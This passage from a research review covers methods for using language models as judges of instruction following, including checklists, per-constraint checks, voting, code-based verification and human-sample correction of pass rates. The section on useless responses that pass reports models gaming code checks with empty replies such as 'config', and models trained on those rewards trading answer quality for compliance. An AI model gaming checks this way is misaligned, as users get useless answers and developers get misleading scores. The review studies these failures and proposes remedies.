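Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their results, then tried them on newer models. On the 48 fixed cases, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and the two versions gave different pass/fail verdicts on 12.5% of the cases. On a larger set, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the verdicts differed on 33%. The fixed cases showed the direction of the change but understated its size. Adjusting the scores reduced the disagreement on the larger set to 19%.

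Test cases also need to come from the judge's actual task. After the Mistral upgrade that ruined its scores for research proposals, the judge could still tell good from bad in code reviews. For instruction following, a developer could run every new version of the judge on a fixed ladder of responses like the water notices. Because the responses never change, a drop in their pass rate from 97% to 11% would mean the judge had changed.

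## Which judging procedures improve detection

A developer whose judge misses too many violations can switch to a stronger model or change the judging procedure. Most tests of procedures used models from 2025 or earlier, so the gains may differ for newer judges.

### Giving the judge a checklist

Wen and colleagues had judges rank responses either by their checklist scores or by comparing pairs without a checklist. The table shows Kendall's tau for both procedures.

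| Judge and procedure | Average | Single request | Several turns | With a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, checklist | 0.572 | 0.561 | 0.599 | 0.555 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, pairs | 0.513 | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
| GLM-4.6, checklist | 0.422 | 0.429 | 0.428 | 0.409 |
| GLM-4.6, pairs | 0.270 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, checklist | 0.395 | 0.359 | 0.412 | 0.415 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, pairs | 0.288 | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 |

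All twelve models that ranked responses with and without the checklist did better on average with it. But on single requests, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without it. The checklist helped most in conversations and with system prompts, where a constraint may appear several messages before the response. Without a checklist, the judge has to find that constraint first. If the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, the judge also has to decide which one takes priority.

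People had corrected these checklists by hand. The gain could be smaller if a developer uses checklists that a model wrote and no one corrected, because the judge may not check a constraint that the model left out.

The checklist was less useful for picking a single winner. In the test with eight responses to each of 300 new instructions, eight of the twelve judges chose slightly better responses by comparing pairs. GPT-5-mini's choices satisfied 85.7% of the constraints when it compared pairs and 83.8% when it used a checklist. Ties may explain the difference. A list of five constraints allows only six scores, so several responses can share the top one, while a direct comparison can still separate them. But comparing every pair of eight responses takes 28 calls, and scoring them with a checklist takes eight.

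### One constraint at a time

Wen and colleagues' judges applied each checklist in a single call. Pan and colleagues tested whether a separate call for each constraint works better, with and without an explanation before the verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy on a sample from RubricEval.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
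| Whole checklist, explanations first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One constraint at a time, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One constraint at a time, explanation first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

With explanations, separate calls raised accuracy by 12 points for GPT-4.1 and 7 for Qwen2.5-32B. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to miss constraints when it checks many at once. This fits Liao and colleagues' finding that judges became more lenient on most rules when given all 57 together.

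However, the way the team built RubricEval probably exaggerates the gain. The labels in the easy set are verdicts that four judges agreed on only when they checked each constraint separately, so the labels favour separate checks. GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges, so its 95.7% on the easy set mostly shows that it repeated its earlier verdicts.

The hard set is a fairer test, because the four judges disagreed under both procedures and two other models assigned the labels. On this set, separate calls raised accuracy by only 4 points for GPT-4.1 (from 59.0% to 63.2%) and 5 for Qwen2.5-32B (from 57.6% to 62.8%). On instructions with system prompts, both judges did better with the whole checklist. Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a judge caught more violations or raised fewer false alarms.

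The instructions that Pan and colleagues collected have 4.8 constraints on average, so checking each constraint separately takes about five times as many calls as checking them all at once. But separate checks with explanations narrowed the gap between different judges' scores on CFBench.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In Pan and colleagues' test, asking the judge to explain its verdict before giving it raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points. When Wen and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, GLM-4.6's tau fell from 0.422 to 0.284 with a checklist, but only from 0.270 to 0.253 when it compared pairs. Qwen3-32B's tau fell by about 0.03 with a checklist and 0.02 without one. Reasoning may help more when a judge has a list to work through, although two models are too few to establish that. On MCJudgeBench, reasoning also improved the macro-F1 of all four models tested with and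 without it.

Reasoning can also just make a judge stricter, as it did with GPT-4.1 on VIFBench. A developer should therefore measure both missed violations and false alarms before adopting a step-by-step prompt.

### Taking a vote

Wen and colleagues also ran judges several times and used the majority verdict. GLM-4.6's tau rose from 0.422 with one run to 0.460 with three and 0.484 with five, then stayed at 0.484 with seven and was 0.480 with nine. Qwen3-32B's tau rose only from 0.285 to 0.298 with three runs, and more runs didn't raise it further. Even with five runs, GLM-4.6 ranked responses less accurately than GPT-5-mini did with one (0.519).

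To see why the gains stop, suppose a judge checks the same violation several times, and each run is independent:

| Chance of catching it in one run | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 90% |
| 30% | 16% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Voting over repeated runs helps if the judge is right in most of them and hurts if it is wrong in most. If a judge misreads a guideline the same way every time, all its votes repeat the error. Once a few votes have removed most of the random errors, adding more does little to reduce the errors that remain. This is probably why requiring repeated failing runs for a flag removed fewer than half of the flags from some of MagicSchool's judges.

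Votes from different models might help more, because the models may make different mistakes. But in Pan and colleagues' preliminary tests, a majority vote of the four judges used to build RubricEval, each from a different company, was right on only 69.5% of the cases where the judges disagreed. OpenAI's o3, which was not one of the four, was right on 79.9% by itself. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did better after reading the four judges' explanations, but that result covers only the cases where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 then agreed, which were probably easier.

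### Using code for what it can count

A judge that keeps misjudging word counts needs a different method rather than more votes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, compared automatic verdicts with those of three experts on 1,000 constraints, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The table shows the agreement between automatic and expert verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa. In the last column, scripts checked the constraints they could and a model checked the rest.

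| Constraint | Model judging its own response | Separate model | Scripts and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Format | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Keywords | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Meaning | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Logic and relations | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The perfect score for length is unsurprising, because a word count has only one right answer once everyone agrees on what counts as a word. The rise to 0.85 for meaning is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to using a judge that did not write the response, but the separate model in the middle column didn't write it either and reached only 0.74.

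Su and colleagues built a tool, NSVIF, that decides for itself which constraints to check with code. They call it neuro-symbolic because it combines a language model with formal logic. It works in four steps:

1. A model lists the constraints in the instruction and writes a logical formula for how they combine.
2. The model sorts the constraints into those that code can check, such as a word limit, and those that need interpretation, such as tone.
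3. It writes a short Python program for each constraint that code can check, and a separate prompt for each one that needs interpretation.
4. The tool runs all the checks, and a logic solver puts the results into the formula.

If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts to repair it by default and then judges the constraint itself.

For example, an instruction might ask for at most 140 words in a positive tone, with either a phone number or an email address. The formula is:

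> length and tone and (phone or email)

A cheerful 120-word response with an email address but no phone number satisfies the formula, so it complies. A judge using a plain list of requirements might count the missing phone number as a violation.

The table compares this tool with other procedures on VIFBench. GPT-4.1 was the model in every row.

| Procedure | Violating responses accepted (of 429) | Compliant responses rejected (of 391) |
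|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 347 | 2 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 |
| Debate between three roles | 117 | 60 |
| Formula, with a model checking every constraint | 81 | 49 |
| Formula, with code and a model (NSVIF) | 23 | 18 |

In the debate, GPT-4.1 played a literalist who listed the constraints, a pragmatist who summarized the intent behind them, and a skeptic who questioned the process. Adding code reduced missed violations from 19% to 5% and false alarms from 13% to 5% (last two rows), so the gain did not come from making the judge stricter.

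Stronger models benefited too. Qwen3-Max accepted 58% of the violating responses when it judged them directly. With NSVIF it accepted about 1%, calculated from the published scores, and its false alarms hardly changed. GPT-4o mini got worse with NSVIF, rejecting about 75% of the compliant responses. It put constraints in the wrong group for 508 of the 820 instructions. In one case, it checked whether a text was on the right topic by searching for the word "education".

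All 23 of GPT-4.1's misses with NSVIF occurred because the model altered the response while passing it to the checking program, and the altered version complied. A developer could probably prevent this by having ordinary software pass on the original text. Of the 18 false alarms, 12 came from the model's own verdicts on constraints that needed interpretation.

VIFBench suits this method well. Code can check eight of its ten types of constraint, and the team chose the other two, tone and topic, because people disagree about them least. The gain would probably be smaller for instructions that are mostly about style or content.

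Some constraints need code and a model together. Wen and colleagues give the example of ten titles with at most eight words each. Code can count the words, but it may not be able to find the titles. A model could extract them first, though any extraction mistake would carry over to the count.

### Useless responses that pass

A program can count correctly and still pass a response that defeats the purpose of the instruction. Yoon and colleagues studied this problem in October 2026, using IFBench requests with an added constraint that code can check. When one constraint required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave this reply an average of 2 out of 10 for how well it answered the request. Without the constraint, the same model's answer scored 9.33. Among the frontier models studied, those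 that passed more code checks tended to have lower quality scores.

Researchers trained models in five set-ups, rewarding them for the share of code checks they passed. Average compliance rose from 27% to 45%, but average quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Asked to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times, one trained model answered "config".

Judges assign the quality scores using a prompt that rewards depth and creativity, so a constraint that restricts the answer may lower the score even if the model answers as well as the constraint allows. But it is clear without a quality score that "config" explains nothing.

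The obvious remedy is for the judge to treat the request as a constraint too. Code would check for repeated words, and a model would check whether the response explains the function. This brings back the risk of judging errors, but only for the part that code can't check.

For training, Yoon and colleagues also tried a remedy that takes less compute and needs no judge. They measured how likely the original model would be to write the response if it saw the request without the constraint. A one-word explanation of a function, for example, would be very unlikely. A response that passed at least one code check received a bonus if its likelihood fell between those of two answers the original model wrote, one with the constraint and one without. Responses above that range received no bonus, because rewarding likelihood without a limit had led a model to repeat predictable phrases. With this reward,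 compliance rose to only 35%, but quality stayed at 4.6.

### Correcting a pass rate with a human sample

A developer who only wants to know how often a model complies can tolerate some wrong verdicts, because people can check a sample of the judge's verdicts and use the results to correct the estimated compliance rate.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, did this for formatting constraints, such as a ban on bullet points. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each gave 150,000 verdicts on responses by ten models, and they agreed on 88% of them. The researchers reviewed 6,654 of the 18,492 disagreements and chose the verdict with better support. They sorted the disagreements into groups by the model that wrote the response, which judge had passed it, the kind of formatting, and whether the constraint required or banned it. The share of reviewed cases that complied then served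 as the estimate for the rest of the group:

> estimated passes = passes both judges agreed on + sum over groups of (disagreements × share of reviewed cases that complied)

Suppose two judges check 1,000 constraints. Both pass 700, both fail 180, and they disagree on 120. People review 40 of the disagreements:

| Disagreement | Cases | Reviewed | Complied | Estimated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
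| Only the first judge passed it | 80 | 20 | 15 | 60 |
| Only the second judge passed it | 40 | 20 | 2 | 4 |

The corrected pass rate is (700 + 60 + 4)/1,000, or 76.4%. The first judge alone would have reported 78% and the second 74%.

This corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. Of the 60 unreviewed cases that only the first judge passed, about 45 complied and 15 did not, but the developer doesn't know which. The developer can use the estimate in a benchmark score, but not to decide which responses to fix or to reward in training.

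It is also less certain when a score depends on several constraints at once. Gao and colleagues estimate how often a response meets all three of its constraints by multiplying the probabilities of meeting each one. If two disputed constraints each have a 50% chance of being satisfied, multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are. But if the response always satisfies both or neither, the correct figure is 50%.

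A correction based on one model's responses may not suit another's. The reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 Mini in 84% of the disagreements they reviewed about GPT-5.6 Sol's responses, and in nearly all of those about Qwen3-235B's. In a side experiment, Gao and colleagues used one set of weights for all models, calculated from a slightly different set of reviewed cases. Qwen3.6-27B's rate of meeting all three constraints changed from 65.5% to 64.4%. This 1.1-point change is larger than the 0.9-point gap between this model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the main results.

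Nobody reviewed the verdicts on which both judges agreed, which is the largest gap in the method. If both judges in the example had overlooked violations in 35 of the 700 cases they passed, the true rate would be 72.9%, lower than either judge's own figure. A developer can look for such errors by also reviewing a random sample of the agreed passes. Finding 5 violations in a sample of 100 would suggest about 35 in all 700, but with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be from about 15 to 80.
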